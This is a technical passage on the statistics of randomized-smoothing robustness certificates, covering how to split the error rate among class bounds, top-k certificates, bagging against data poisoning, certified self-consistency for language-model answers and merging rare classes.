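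An appendix to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* briefly gives the core of this argument. It chooses the runner-up from the same votes used to compute the bounds and explains why choosing the wrong runner-up does not matter. It assumes more about A, which it defines as the class with the highest class probability without explaining how to find that class from votes.

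Dividing $\alpha$ into two shares is more cautious than necessary. The radius is too large only if the combined error in the two estimates exceeds the combined safety margin. In large samples, the probability of this is at most $\alpha/2$ and usually much lower. If the observed proportions in the example were the true class probabilities, the chance of a radius that is too large would be about 0.00007 with two shares and 0.000003 with Goodman's intervals, compared with the allowed $\alpha$ of 0.001.

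### The objection to two shares

Delattre and colleagues call the division by two an error. They attribute it to Voráček's paper and to an earlier one by Voracek and Hein (2023), *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, on certificates that measure a change by the sum of its absolute pixel differences. They believe a valid certificate needs simultaneous intervals for all $K$ classes, each with a failure probability of $\alpha/K$. SimuEM, a procedure for certifying several top labels at once, also divides $\alpha$ by $K$.

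Their counterexample is a short program that computes a probability under a multinomial distribution, with and without the Bonferroni correction, and compares it with $1-\alpha$. The appendix describing the program gives no figures. It compares $\alpha/K$ with an undivided $\alpha$ and mentions $\alpha/2$ only in its title.

In an invented case with $\alpha = 0.05$, $p_A$ is 0.46 and the other nine classes have probability 0.06 each. Every one of these nine classes gets an upper bound with a failure probability of $\alpha/2 = 0.025$. In large samples, at least one of the nine bounds is too low in 20% to 23% of batches. Delattre and colleagues are therefore right that bounds at $\alpha/2$ do not hold simultaneously with 95% probability.

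The certificate does not need all nine upper bounds to hold at once, because it uses only the highest. That bound is below 0.06 only if all nine are too low in the same batch. If the nine errors were independent, the probability of this would be $0.025^9$, or about $4 \times 10^{-15}$. It is even less likely for vote counts, because a low count for one class tends to go with higher counts for the others. A failure of simultaneous coverage does not refute the certificate, because it does not show that the radii are too large in more than a share $\alpha$ of batches.

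Delattre and colleagues also write that dividing by two relies on an assumption about how the variables depend on one another. The four-step argument makes no such assumption, since the union bound holds for any two errors. The argument also applies to their class partitioning method, which uses an earlier sample to select A and group the rarer classes. Only the bounds for A and for the group containing the true runner-up have to hold, so two shares would be enough there too.

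### When the same votes choose the class

The objection is stronger when the same batch of votes is used to select A and to compute the bounds. Delattre and colleagues describe their $\alpha/K$ rule in this setting, where A is the class with the highest lower bound and the runner-up comes from the upper bounds of the same intervals. The first of the four steps then fails, because A is no longer a fixed class and part of its lead may be due to chance.

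A proof by the union bound now needs more statements. Suppose the lower bounds of all $K$ classes hold, along with the upper bounds of the two most probable classes. If the most probable class leads the vote, the certificate is sound for the same reason as before. If another class leads, its lower bound is at most its probability, which is at most the probability of the most probable class and therefore at most that class's upper bound. The procedure therefore abstains.

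This makes $K+2$ statements, so Clopper–Pearson bounds that each have failure probability $\alpha/(K+2)$ give a guarantee at every sample size. The number of classes matters again, but this time because any class might lead by luck, not because every rival needs a valid upper bound. Delattre and colleagues use two-sided intervals for all $K$ classes, which are also valid but contain $2K$ limits. For ten classes, that is 20 statements when 12 are enough.

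Even so, two shares come close to the intended error rate in large samples. The right class gets a radius that is too large with probability at most $\alpha/2$. A wrong class gets a certificate only if its lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others. This condition is stricter than the test in PREDICT, the procedure that returns a label without a radius, so Hung and Fithian's result for that test implies that a wrong class is certified with probability at most $\alpha$ times the chance that a wrong class leads. The total error probability is at most $1.5\alpha$, however many classes there are, and at most $\alpha$ if the right class leads at least half the time. In the example with 10,000 votes, a wrong class is so unlikely to lead that the risk of certifying one is negligible.

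Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023) use two shares in this way in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*. Their algorithm draws $n$ votes, sorts the counts, and bounds the shares of the two classes with the most votes, using limits from the beta distribution and a Bonferroni correction for two. They describe the coverage as guaranteed and the method as requiring much less computation than intervals for all classes. The four-step argument does not prove that guarantee, because the algorithm uses the same votes to pick A, but the large-sample limit of $1.5\alpha$ does apply.

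They chose a single batch because CERTIFY can select the wrong class from its small first sample and cannot correct the mistake without starting again. But this mistake usually leads only to abstention, and in the example it would happen about 0.1% of the time with a first sample of 100 votes. Drawing those votes separately adds 1% to the computation and, with Clopper–Pearson bounds, makes two shares valid at every sample size.

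Cullen and colleagues also measured how much a second bound can matter on ImageNet. They compared CERTIFY's one-bound formula with the Rényi divergence formula, which uses bounds on both classes, and counted the images with a certified radius above 0.05:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | One-bound formula | Rényi formula, two bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 97% |
| 1 | 89% | 97% |
| 2 | 76% | 97% |
| 5 | 42% | 91% |

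These counts include images that the smoothed classifier labels wrongly. At $\sigma = 5$, it labels only 9% of images correctly, so most of the certificates are for wrong labels.

They present such gains as a reason to compute several formulas, including a new one based on differential privacy, and keep the largest radius. But they leave out the two-bound version of Cohen and colleagues' formula, which gives the largest radius that can be certified from bounds on $p_A$ and $p_B$. For the 10,000 votes above, with two shares, that version gives 0.146 and the Rényi formula gives 0.130. The improvement over CERTIFY therefore comes from the second bound and requires only one formula.

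### Naming the runner-up, or bounding the gap directly

Another approach is to test for the runner-up before drawing the main sample. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) applies Hung and Fithian's test to a first sample to find the winner and the runner-up with confidence $1-\alpha$. If the test cannot identify a runner-up, the method uses CERTIFY's single bound instead.

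If B is chosen as the runner-up from the first sample but C is more probable, a valid upper bound on B's probability can still produce a radius that is too large. The total error must therefore include the chance of choosing the wrong class as well as the chances that the two bounds fail. Taking the highest upper bound in the main sample avoids this risk and never requires falling back on a single bound, because the true runner-up does not have to be identified.

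Using two shares still leaves some slack because each probability is bounded separately. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) tries to recover it by bounding the gap between the two classes directly. For each candidate gap, the method searches for the class probabilities that make the observed result most likely without exceeding that gap, and rejects the candidate if the result would still be too improbable. The method assumes that the two most probable classes are already known, so it does not solve the problem of selecting them.

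Liang compares the direct method with a standard procedure that is described inconsistently, with $\alpha/K$ in the algorithm and $\alpha/2$ in the formula for the bounds. On CIFAR-10, the direct method raised the share of images certified at a radius of 0.5 from 77.4% to 78.0%, and at 2.5 from 58.2% to 61.4%. Gains of this size are plausible. Liang also reports that the direct method certifies 53.8% of images at every radius from 3.0 to 4.5, where the standard procedure certifies none, which is hard to reconcile with a valid bound. With 100 votes, ten classes and $\alpha = 0.001$, using all of $\alpha$ for one bound instead of $\alpha/K$ increases the radius from a unanimous vote by only about 10%.

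## Top-k predictions and other decisions made by voting

Some applications need only a short list of likely labels. An image search service, for instance, can be useful if the right label is among its five suggestions. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, by Jinyuan Jia, Xiaoyu Cao, Binghui Wang and Neil Gong, extends Cohen and colleagues' theorem to such lists. The smoothed classifier returns the $k$ labels with the highest class probabilities, where $k$ is smaller than the number of classes $K$. A certificate for one label gives a radius within which that label stays on the list. Computing it involves comparing the label with several others at once, because a label drops off the list only when $k$ others have higher probabilities.

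### The top-k radius

Let $\underline{p_\ell}$ be a lower bound on the probability of the label $\ell$. Take the $k$ highest upper bounds among its rivals, and let $\overline{s_t}$ be the sum of the $t$ smallest of those $k$ bounds. The certified radius is the value of $R$ that solves

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_\ell}) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) = \min_{1 \le t \le k} \frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\overline{s_t}) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

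The left side is the lowest probability that the label could have after a change of length $R$, as in the ordinary certificate. The right side is an upper bound on the probability of the least likely of any $k$ other labels after the same change. If the least likely of them is still less likely than the label, fewer than $k$ labels rank above it, so it stays in the top $k$.

Bounding the rivals' summed probability gives a tighter upper bound on the weakest rival's probability than bounding each rival separately. After the change, $t$ rivals together can have a probability of at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\overline{s_t}) + R/\sigma)$. The smallest of $t$ numbers is never above their average, so dividing this bound by $t$ bounds the weakest rival's probability. Separate bounds are looser because any one rival could occupy the region where the change raises its probability the most, but the rivals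 cannot all occupy it, since the base classifier gives each noisy copy only one label.

Take the cat photograph and a list of three labels, and treat the vote shares as the true probabilities. Cat has 0.64, and its three strongest rivals are dog with 0.21, frog with 0.06 and deer with 0.04. Each value of $t$ gives a radius of its own:

| $t$ | Rivals in the sum | Combined probability | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
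| 1 | Deer | 0.04 | $1.05\sigma$ |
| 2 | Deer, frog | 0.10 | $1.13\sigma$ |
| 3 | Deer, frog, dog | 0.31 | $1.07\sigma$ |

All three are valid, so the certificate uses the largest, $1.13\sigma$. The radius for keeping cat in first place was $0.58\sigma$. At a distance of $1.1\sigma$, cat's probability could fall to 0.229. Deer alone could rise to 0.258 and frog alone to 0.325, so either could pass cat. But their combined probability could reach at most 0.428, so at least one of them would be at 0.214 or lower, below cat.

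The sum of the upper bounds can exceed the probability left over for the rivals, and can even exceed one. The rivals' total probability is at most $1-\underline{p_\ell}$, so the procedure replaces $\overline{s_t}$ with this value whenever it is lower.

For $k=1$ the equation reduces to the formula for a single label. For larger $k$ it usually has no closed-form solution, so the procedure solves it for each $t$ by binary search. As $R$ increases, the left side falls and the right side rises, so they cross exactly once. The search halves an interval around the crossing until the interval is narrower than a tolerance ($10^{-5}$ in the experiments). It then returns the lower end, so numerical error can only make the radius slightly too small. The procedure keeps the largest of the $k$ results and abstains if none is positive.

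### BinoCP and SimuEM

The top-k paper offers two ways to get the bounds from the votes. BinoCP uses one Clopper–Pearson bound and obtains the rest by subtraction, as CERTIFY does:

$$\underline{p_\ell} = \text{the } \alpha \text{ quantile of } \mathrm{Beta}(n_\ell,\; n-n_\ell+1), \qquad \overline{p_i} = 1-\underline{p_\ell} \text{ for every rival } i.$$

SimuEM bounds every class from its own count, with a failure probability of $\alpha/K$ for each:

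$$\underline{p_\ell} = \text{the } \tfrac{\alpha}{K} \text{ quantile of } \mathrm{Beta}(n_\ell,\; n-n_\ell+1),$$

$$\overline{p_i} = \text{the } 1-\tfrac{\alpha}{K} \text{ quantile of } \mathrm{Beta}(n_i+1,\; n-n_i).$$

The procedure takes the label as an input, and the experiments use the true label of the test image. Because the label is not chosen from the votes, the procedure does not need a separate first sample.

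With a fixed label, the certificate doesn't need to divide $\alpha$ into $K$ shares. The argument for two shares extends to $k+1$, one for the label's lower bound and one for the upper bound of each of the $k$ rivals that are truly the most probable. The certificate can use the $k$ highest upper bounds in the sample because they are at least as high, rank by rank, as the bounds of those rivals. A top-five certificate on ImageNet could therefore divide $\alpha$ by six instead of by 1,000.

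Jia and his co-authors considered Goodman's intervals and those of Sison and Glaz before using Clopper–Pearson bounds. They rejected Goodman's because the chi-square approximation requires an expected count of at least five in every class, and some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes fall short of that even with a very large number of votes. They rejected Sison and Glaz's because their confidence level is only approximately $1-\alpha$ and can be slightly below it.

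The rule of five is only a convention, but the case against Goodman's method is stronger here than for ordinary certificates. When one class gets nearly all the votes, the label in third or fifth place may have only a few. A top-k certificate for that label depends on the lower limit for a rare class, and Goodman's formula sets the lower limit too high most often for rare classes.

The 2019 experiments reused Cohen and colleagues' base classifiers, with 100,000 votes per image, $\sigma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.001$ and SimuEM. At a radius of 0.5, the certified accuracy on ImageNet was 46.6% for the top label, 57.8% for the top three and 62.8% for the top five. An image counts towards the top-five figure if its true label is certain to stay among the five most probable under any change shorter than 0.5. On CIFAR-10, it was 45.2% for the top label, 58.8% for the top two and 67.2% for the top three.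 Changing $\alpha$ made little difference.

SimuEM certified more images at small radii, and BinoCP certified more at large ones. BinoCP's weakness at small radii is easiest to see from its own solution of the radius equation. With $1-\underline{p_\ell}$ in place of every sum, the minimum always falls at $t=k$, and the equation gives

$$R = \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_\ell}) + \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{k}{k+1}\right)\right].$$

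This is positive only if $\underline{p_\ell}$ is above $1/(k+1)$. For $k = 3$, a label with more than a quarter of the probability must be among the top three, since three others cannot each have as much. If $\underline{p_\ell}$ is below a quarter, BinoCP has to abstain, even if the label is clearly in second place and the rest of the votes are scattered over hundreds of classes. SimuEM can still certify such a label because it uses the rivals' counts. It also gives a larger radius for a moderately clear winner. If the cat photograph's vote shares came from 100,000 votes, SimuEM would give cat a top-three radius of $1.11\sigma$ and BinoCP would give $1.02\sigma$.

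Large radii occur when the label has nearly all the votes. The small remaining probability is then a good enough upper bound for the rival classes, so SimuEM gains almost nothing by dividing $\alpha$ among $K$ classes. For a unanimous vote on ImageNet, the top-three radius is $4.49\sigma$ with BinoCP and $4.31\sigma$ with SimuEM.

The top-k paper also extends PREDICT to lists. The new version tests the largest count against the second largest, the second against the third, and so on down to the count in place $k+1$. It abstains if any test fails. This checks the order of the list as well as its contents, so two labels nearly tied for first place can cause an abstention even when both clearly belong in the top three.

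### Votes from models trained on random subsets

An attacker who cannot alter a model's input may still be able to mount a data poisoning attack, which changes, deletes or inserts training examples so that the trained model makes errors. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that bagging, an old technique, limits the effect of such attacks. Bagging trains a model on each of many random subsets of the training data and labels a test image by the models' majority vote.

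Here the sampling is over subsets of the training data, and the test image is unchanged. Each subset consists of $s$ examples drawn with replacement from the $m$ training examples. A vote is the label that a model trained on one subset gives to the test image, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two leading labels over all possible subsets. The certificate requires a lower bound on $p_A$ and an upper bound on $p_B$, and it is stated as a number of poisoned examples rather than a distance.

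Suppose the attacker modifies $r$ examples. A random subset avoids all of them with probability $(1-r/m)^s$, and a model trained on a clean subset votes as it would have done without the attack. In the worst case, every affected model would have voted for A and now votes for B. This lowers A's probability and raises B's by the share of affected models, so A stays ahead if

$$2\left[1-\left(1-\frac{r}{m}\right)^s\right] < \underline{p_A}-\overline{p_B},$$

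apart from a negligible rounding term. If the attacker can only delete examples, the factor of 2 disappears. Jia and colleagues prove that no larger number can be certified without further assumptions about how the models learn.

The main example is MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. With subsets of 100 images, 100 poisoned examples affect about 15% of the models, so any digit whose label leads by more than 31 percentage points, after allowing for sampling error, is safe. With 1,000 models, 91.1% of the test digits were correctly labelled and certified against 100 poisoned examples. Larger subsets make each model more accurate, but they are also more likely to contain a poisoned example. As a result, accuracy without an attack rises, but certified accuracy falls faster as $r$ grows.

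Each vote takes far more computation here than in smoothing, because it requires training a model. Jia and colleagues therefore used the same 1,000 models for all 10,000 test images. The union bound still holds, even though an unlucky set of models could distort the votes on many images at once. The bounds come from SimuEM, with $\alpha$ divided among the test images as well as the classes. At $\alpha = 0.001$ each bound has a failure probability of $10^{-8}$, and the chance that any of the 10,000 certificates is wrong is meant to stay below 0.1%. When the models agree, dividing $\alpha$ among the images only slightly reduces the number of poisoned examples a certificate covers. With subsets of 100, a unanimous vote certifies a digit against 393 poisoned examples, compared with 403 if it were the only digit tested.

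Two details slightly weaken the stated guarantee. First, the printed formula for the upper bound uses the lower bound's parameters, so it gives the upper bound for a count that is one vote too low. The version in the top-k paper is correct. Second, the procedure picks the winning label from the same votes it uses for the bounds, so $\alpha$ should be divided by $K+2$ instead of $K$. With ten classes, dividing by $K$ means the union bound guarantees an error of at most $1.2\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$.

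*A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses nearly the same procedure but bounds only the two leading classes, at $\alpha/2$ each, and caps the runner-up's bound at $1-\underline{p_A}$. Other defences do not use confidence bounds. *Run-Off Election* (2023) distinguishes stochastic certificates, which come from random subsets, from deterministic ones, which come from a fixed ensemble. If each training example goes to exactly one model, for instance, inserting or deleting an example can change only one vote, so the certificate can be computed from the vote counts alone.

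Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, put the randomness into training with the sampled Gaussian mechanism, which picks a random part of the data at each step and adds normal noise to its combined effect on the model. Differential privacy then limits how far a given number of poisoned examples can shift the label probabilities. The certificate again covers the label of one test input, and the team reports guarantees more than twice as large as earlier ones.

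*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) gives the most general version so far. It covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker poisons the training data and also alters the test input. Separate limits apply to the number of corrupted examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. Each vote comes from training a model on a random subset of the data, with noise added to the features and labels, and applying it to a noisy copy of the test input.

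The Neyman–Pearson argument is hard to apply to such a mixture of random steps. Rose and Oprea instead use measures called f-divergences to compute how much the attack can change the distribution of noisy training sets and inputs. However complicated the attack is, the votes are needed only to calculate the same two bounds, $\underline{p_A}$ and $\overline{p_B}$, which split the probability three ways when combined with the remainder. The certificate holds if A stays ahead of B in every three-way split within the permitted divergence of this one.

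### Repeated answers from a language model

A language model that samples its output can give different answers to the same question. Self-consistency, a common way to improve accuracy, runs the model on the question many times and returns the most frequent final answer. The vote counts are again multinomial if the runs are independent and the prompt and settings stay fixed. Counting the votes also requires a rule for when two answers are the same, so that "0.5" and "1/2" do not split the vote.

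Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, certify that the most frequent answer is the one the model is most likely to give. There is no attacker and no radius, so the only possible error is that luck in the sampling has put the wrong answer ahead. If $\delta$ is the gap between the two highest probabilities, they show that the chance of this after $n$ answers is at most

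$$(K-1)\,e^{-n\delta^2/2}.$$

When the top answer has probability 0.46, the runner-up has 0.22 and there are ten possible answers, 317 samples bring this bound below 0.001. A sharper bound in the same paper depends on $(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2$ instead of the squared gap. If the remaining probabilities are those in the earlier example of a vote without a majority, where the third answer has 0.15, only 155 samples are needed to bring the sharper bound below 0.001.

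Both calculations assume known probabilities, and a free-form question has no fixed list of possible answers. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan therefore test the observed leader separately against the runner-up and against all the remaining answers combined. Passing both tests implies that the leader is ahead of every other answer, including any that has not yet appeared. The procedure repeats the tests after each new answer and stops when both succeed or when it reaches a maximum number of samples.

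On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the method was tested with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. At a permitted error of 0.1 and a maximum of 100 answers per problem, it used 74.9 answers on average and matched the 62.2% accuracy of always using 100. After further training that rewarded agreement among the model's own answers, the average fell to 67.2 and accuracy rose to 85.6%. The certificate provides little evidence that an answer is correct. Even with 100 votes on every problem, the original model's most frequent answer was wrong more than a third of the time, and more votes would only make it more certain which answer the model gives most often.

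The comparison with all the other answers combined is often stricter than necessary. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.30, the runner-up has 0.10 and hundreds of rare answers share the remaining 0.60, the leader is well ahead of each rival but will fail this test however many samples are drawn. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, avoid the problem by dealing separately with answers that have appeared and answers that have not. Their method certifies that one answer, named in advance, is more probable than any other. It divides the permitted error $\varepsilon$ equally among three statements:

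1. The named answer is more probable than the observed runner-up. Any other rival that has appeared has fewer votes, so the evidence against it is stronger still.
2. The named answer's probability is at least some lower bound $L$.
3. No answer that has yet to appear has a probability above some upper bound $U$.

The method issues a certificate when the first test succeeds and $L$ is above $U$. After $t$ samples, $U$ is the smallest $u$ for which $(1-u)^t/u$ is at most $\varepsilon/3$. Here $(1-u)^t$ is the chance that an answer with probability $u$ has not appeared in $t$ draws, and dividing by $u$ accounts for the number of answers that could be that probable. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 100 samples, $U$ is 0.066. The calculation does not use the total number of possible answers, $K$, which SimuEM requires.

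The gain is largest when the answers are widely scattered. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 different answers per problem. With up to 1,024 samples, Ota and colleagues' method certified roughly twice as many of these answers as Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's. On emergency medicine questions, where another model mostly chose among a few options, it certified at least 98% after an average of about 12 samples. Ota and colleagues also tested their method on false claims, which named the observed runner-up instead of the leader. In all but one combination of model and question set, it wrongly certified at most 1.2% of these claims. In the remaining combination, no method they tested exceeded 5.2%, against a permitted 5%.

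The named answer has the same role as the class that CERTIFY selects with its first sample. If the user instead names whichever answer is leading, the guarantee no longer applies. Ota and colleagues note that this case would require a further correction because the leader can change, and leave open whether the number of samples would still be independent of the number of possible answers.

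## Classes with few or no votes

An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, but in practice a few of them get nearly all the votes and hundreds get none. A joint method still gives each class without votes its share of $\alpha$, and Goodman's normal approximation is least accurate for these classes. With 200 classes, 1,000 votes and $\alpha = 0.001$, Goodman's upper limit for a class without votes is 0.020. If 190 classes have no votes, their upper limits add up to almost four, although the probabilities of all 200 classes add up to one.

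A certificate uses only the limits for the leading classes, so rare classes affect the radius mainly by taking up part of $\alpha$. One remedy is to treat the rare classes as a single group. The validity of this depends on whether the groups are fixed before or after the votes are counted.

### Merging rare classes on Tiny-ImageNet

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022), in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, used Goodman's intervals in a search for larger certificates. If a nearby image $x'$ has a certified radius $R'$ large enough to reach the original image $x$, the label is constant throughout the ball around $x'$, so $x$ has a certified radius of at least $R' - \|x'-x\|$. The search moves $x'$ step by step to maximize this bound. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it enlarged more than 80% of the certificates, and the average gain was about 5%.

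Each step of the search requires its own certificate. The algorithm draws votes at $x'$, finds the two highest vote shares, and computes Goodman's lower limit for the leader and his upper limit for the runner-up. It then puts both limits into the two-class radius formula. Cullen and colleagues drew 1,500 votes for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, an ordinary certificate took 0.12 seconds, while the search took 1.1 to 8.0 seconds, depending on the variant.

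Cullen and colleagues report that the confidence intervals took more than 95% of the computing time for some Tiny-ImageNet inputs, both with Goodman's method and with that of Sison and Glaz. They attribute this to the many classes with counts near zero. The software is a more likely cause than Goodman's formula, which is unlikely to be slow because 200 classes need only 200 square roots and the certificate uses just two of the intervals.

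They merged all classes with fewer than five votes into one group. If the group had fewer than five votes in total, they set its count to five. They did this to satisfy the rule of five, which they attribute to Goodman, although his article sets no minimum. They found that merging reduced the radius slightly but saved enough time to be worthwhile.

The search is also biased toward steps with lucky votes, because it keeps the largest radius found at any step. Each certificate can be false with probability up to $\alpha$, so after $M$ steps the union bound guarantees only that the chosen certificate is false with probability at most $M\alpha$. Drawing a new batch of votes at the final $x'$ and certifying once from those votes alone would restore the limit of $\alpha$.

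### Merging before and after the count

Classes can be pooled into groups before any votes are drawn. A group's vote count is binomial, like that of a single class. Its probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, so an upper bound on the group's probability is also an upper bound on each member's. With $K'$ groups, counting an unmerged class as a group of one, the union bound allows each interval a failure probability of $\alpha/K'$.

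The proof requires a fixed list of groups, each with a binomial count. It fails when the votes also determine the groups, because the intervals no longer have the failure probability it relies on. Under the five-vote rule, a class joins the merged group because its count is low, so the group's count tends to be too low for its probability. The number of groups, $K'$, also changes from batch to batch.

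The error can be large. Suppose one of 200 classes has a probability of 0.5, 100 have a probability of 0.005 each, and the remaining 99 never occur. In a batch of 1,000 votes, about 44 of the 100 will receive fewer than five votes. These 44 classes have a combined probability of about 0.22 but receive only about 132 votes in total. At $\alpha = 0.05$, Goodman's upper limit for the merged group is about 0.17, so the interval excludes the true value in nearly every batch.

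Classes that are not merged have the opposite bias. Suppose the leading class has a probability of 0.801 and each of the other 199 has a probability of 0.001. In about half of all batches, at least one of these 199 classes gets five or more votes by chance. If only one does, there are three groups, and even the exact lower limit for that class is about 0.0012, which is above its true probability. The joint intervals therefore fail about half the time instead of 5% of the time.

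Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, warn of the same mistake in a related problem. If someone bounds the probabilities of unseen categories and divides $\alpha$ only by the number that turned out to be unseen, the bounds lose coverage because the data determine which categories are counted.

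### Why the certificate survives

These failures do not inflate the certified radius, because the certificate requires only a valid lower bound on the leading class's probability and an upper bound at least as high as the true runner-up's probability. It does not use the lower limit for a rare class or require an upper limit on a group's total probability.

Dividing $\alpha$ by the original $K$ therefore repairs the certificate. In large samples, Goodman's intervals for the $K$ separate classes all hold together with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Merging can only add votes to a rare class's count, and the upper limit rises with the count, so the group's limit is at least as high as each member's own limit. The group's limit still need not bound the group's total probability. In the example with 100 classes at 0.005, using $K = 200$ raises the group's upper limit only to 0.18, still below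 0.22. Forming the groups from a separate sample makes the bound on the total valid as well.

Even $\alpha/K'$ is adequate for the certificate in large samples. There are always at least two groups, so each limit of a two-sided Goodman interval has a failure probability of at most $\alpha/4$. The limits are therefore never tighter than those computed for exactly two groups, whose error level does not depend on the votes. If the leader was chosen beforehand, the probability that either its lower limit or the true runner-up's upper limit fails is at most $\alpha/2$. If the same votes choose the leader, the large-sample bound is $0.75\alpha$ instead of the $1.5\alpha$ for two one-sided shares, because each share is half as large.

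This argument does not make the individual intervals valid. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) deals with intervals for parameters that the data select. It shows that if such intervals hold jointly without conditioning on the selection, there are also joint intervals for all the parameters that are no wider for the selected ones. Reporting only a few selected intervals therefore does not allow them to be narrower. A certificate can use fewer shares because it does not claim a valid interval for whichever class comes second.

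*Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) offers a compromise for people who want intervals for selected classes. It corrects only for the classes that were selected or nearly selected, instead of for every class. If the leading class among 200 has 700 of 1,000 votes and no other has more than 120, none of the others came close to being selected, so an interval for the leading class would need little or no correction for them.

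### The effect on the radius

Two invented photographs each have 1,000 votes, 200 classes and $\alpha = 0.001$. For the first, class A has 700 votes, B has 120 and C has 60. Five classes have ten votes each and 35 have two each. Merging those 35 with the classes that have no votes gives a group with 70 votes, so there are nine groups in all. For the second photograph, A has 600 votes, B has 70 and 110 classes have three each. The merged group has 330 votes, and there are three groups in all.

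| Method | Radius for the first photograph | Radius for the second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 classes separate, $\alpha/K$ each | $0.63\sigma$ | $0.63\sigma$ |
| Rare classes merged, $\alpha/K'$ each | $0.67\sigma$ | $0.20\sigma$ |
| No merging, two shares of $\alpha/2$ | $0.69\sigma$ | $0.70\sigma$ |
| Lower bound for A only | $0.39\sigma$ | $0.13\sigma$ |

All these radii come from Goodman's formula, with two-sided intervals in the first two rows and one-sided bounds in the others. The last two rows assume that A was chosen beforehand.

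For the first photograph, merging increases the radius by about 5%, because dividing $\alpha$ among fewer groups makes the intervals narrower. The slight decrease that Cullen and colleagues observed must therefore come from the changed counts. Raising a small group's count to five adds votes that were not in the sample. If the total includes these votes, both leading shares fall by the same factor, which reduces the radius slightly.

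The possible loss is much larger in the second photograph. The merged group's upper limit exceeds B's, so the certificate treats 110 weak rivals as one strong one. The group doesn't need to be in the comparison when an unmerged rival is available. No member of the group has more than four votes, so B's upper limit is already higher than any member's own limit would be. Leaving the group out would raise the radius from $0.20\sigma$ to $0.68\sigma$.

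### Groups from a separate sample

The class partitioning method of Delattre and colleagues forms its groups from one sample and computes the bounds from another. It works as follows:

1. Draw $n_0$ votes. Call the class with the most votes A and the class with the second most B, and put all the others into one group.
2. If the group has more votes than B, take out its largest class and treat that class separately. Repeat until the group has no more votes than B.
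3. Draw $n$ new votes and count them for A, for each separate class and for the group.
4. If there are $K'$ counts, compute a lower bound for A and an upper bound for each of the others, all with failure probability $\alpha/K'$.
5. Use A's lower bound and the highest of the upper bounds in the two-class radius formula.

The first sample fixes the groups and $K'$, so each count in the new sample is binomial, as in CERTIFY's second sample. Clopper–Pearson bounds therefore keep the overall failure probability at or below $\alpha$ at every sample size.

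For example, with a classifier that has 1,000 classes, the first 100 votes might give A 46, B 21, C 14, D 8 and E 5, with the remaining six scattered. The group starts with 33 votes, more than B's 21. Removing C leaves it with 19, so the algorithm stops with four counts: A, B, C and a group of 997 classes.

Suppose the 10,000 new votes fall as in the earlier example without a majority, with 4,600 for A, 2,200 for B, 1,500 for C and 1,700 for the group, and $\sigma$ and $\alpha$ are again 0.5 and 0.001. Each bound has a failure probability of 0.00025, and the radius is 0.145, compared with 0.136 from separate one-sided bounds for all 1,000 classes. For a class with many votes, bounding four shares instead of 1,000 narrows the bound as much as drawing 86% more votes.

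An unlucky first sample can undo this gain. If the shares among the 10,000 votes were the true probabilities, B would tie or beat all the lower classes combined in about one in ten first samples. The algorithm would then leave C in the group. With 3,200 of the new votes in that group, the radius would fall by half, to about 0.07, but the certificate would still be valid.

Splitting $\alpha$ into two equal shares, without grouping classes, avoids this risk and gives 0.146. With the same new votes, this method never gives a smaller radius than class partitioning. Class partitioning always has at least three counts, so each of its bounds gets at most $\alpha/3$, and a group's count is at least that of its largest member.

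Delattre and colleagues tested class partitioning on 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with $n_0 = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. The base classifiers were a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, both standard image-recognition networks trained with noise. On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.5$, the algorithm usually produced three to five counts, so it divided $\alpha$ among those instead of among 1,000 classes.

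The results appear as curves of certified accuracy, without a table of numerical gains. The tests used $\sigma$ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on ImageNet and 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on CIFAR-10. Class partitioning did about as well as separate bounds for all classes when the noise scattered the votes widely, and came close to CERTIFY's single bound when the votes were concentrated. It beat both in some intermediate cases, with slightly larger gains on ImageNet, where dividing $\alpha$ among all the classes loosens the bounds more. The experiments did not test splitting $\alpha$ into two shares without grouping the classes, which would have been the most useful comparison.

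### Classes that never appear

Statisticians have studied the extreme case of a class with no votes at all. For one class chosen in advance, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound of $3/n$. It comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives $p \approx -\ln(0.05)/n$. For all $K$ classes at once, the union bound raises this to

$$\frac{\ln(K/\alpha)}{n}.$$

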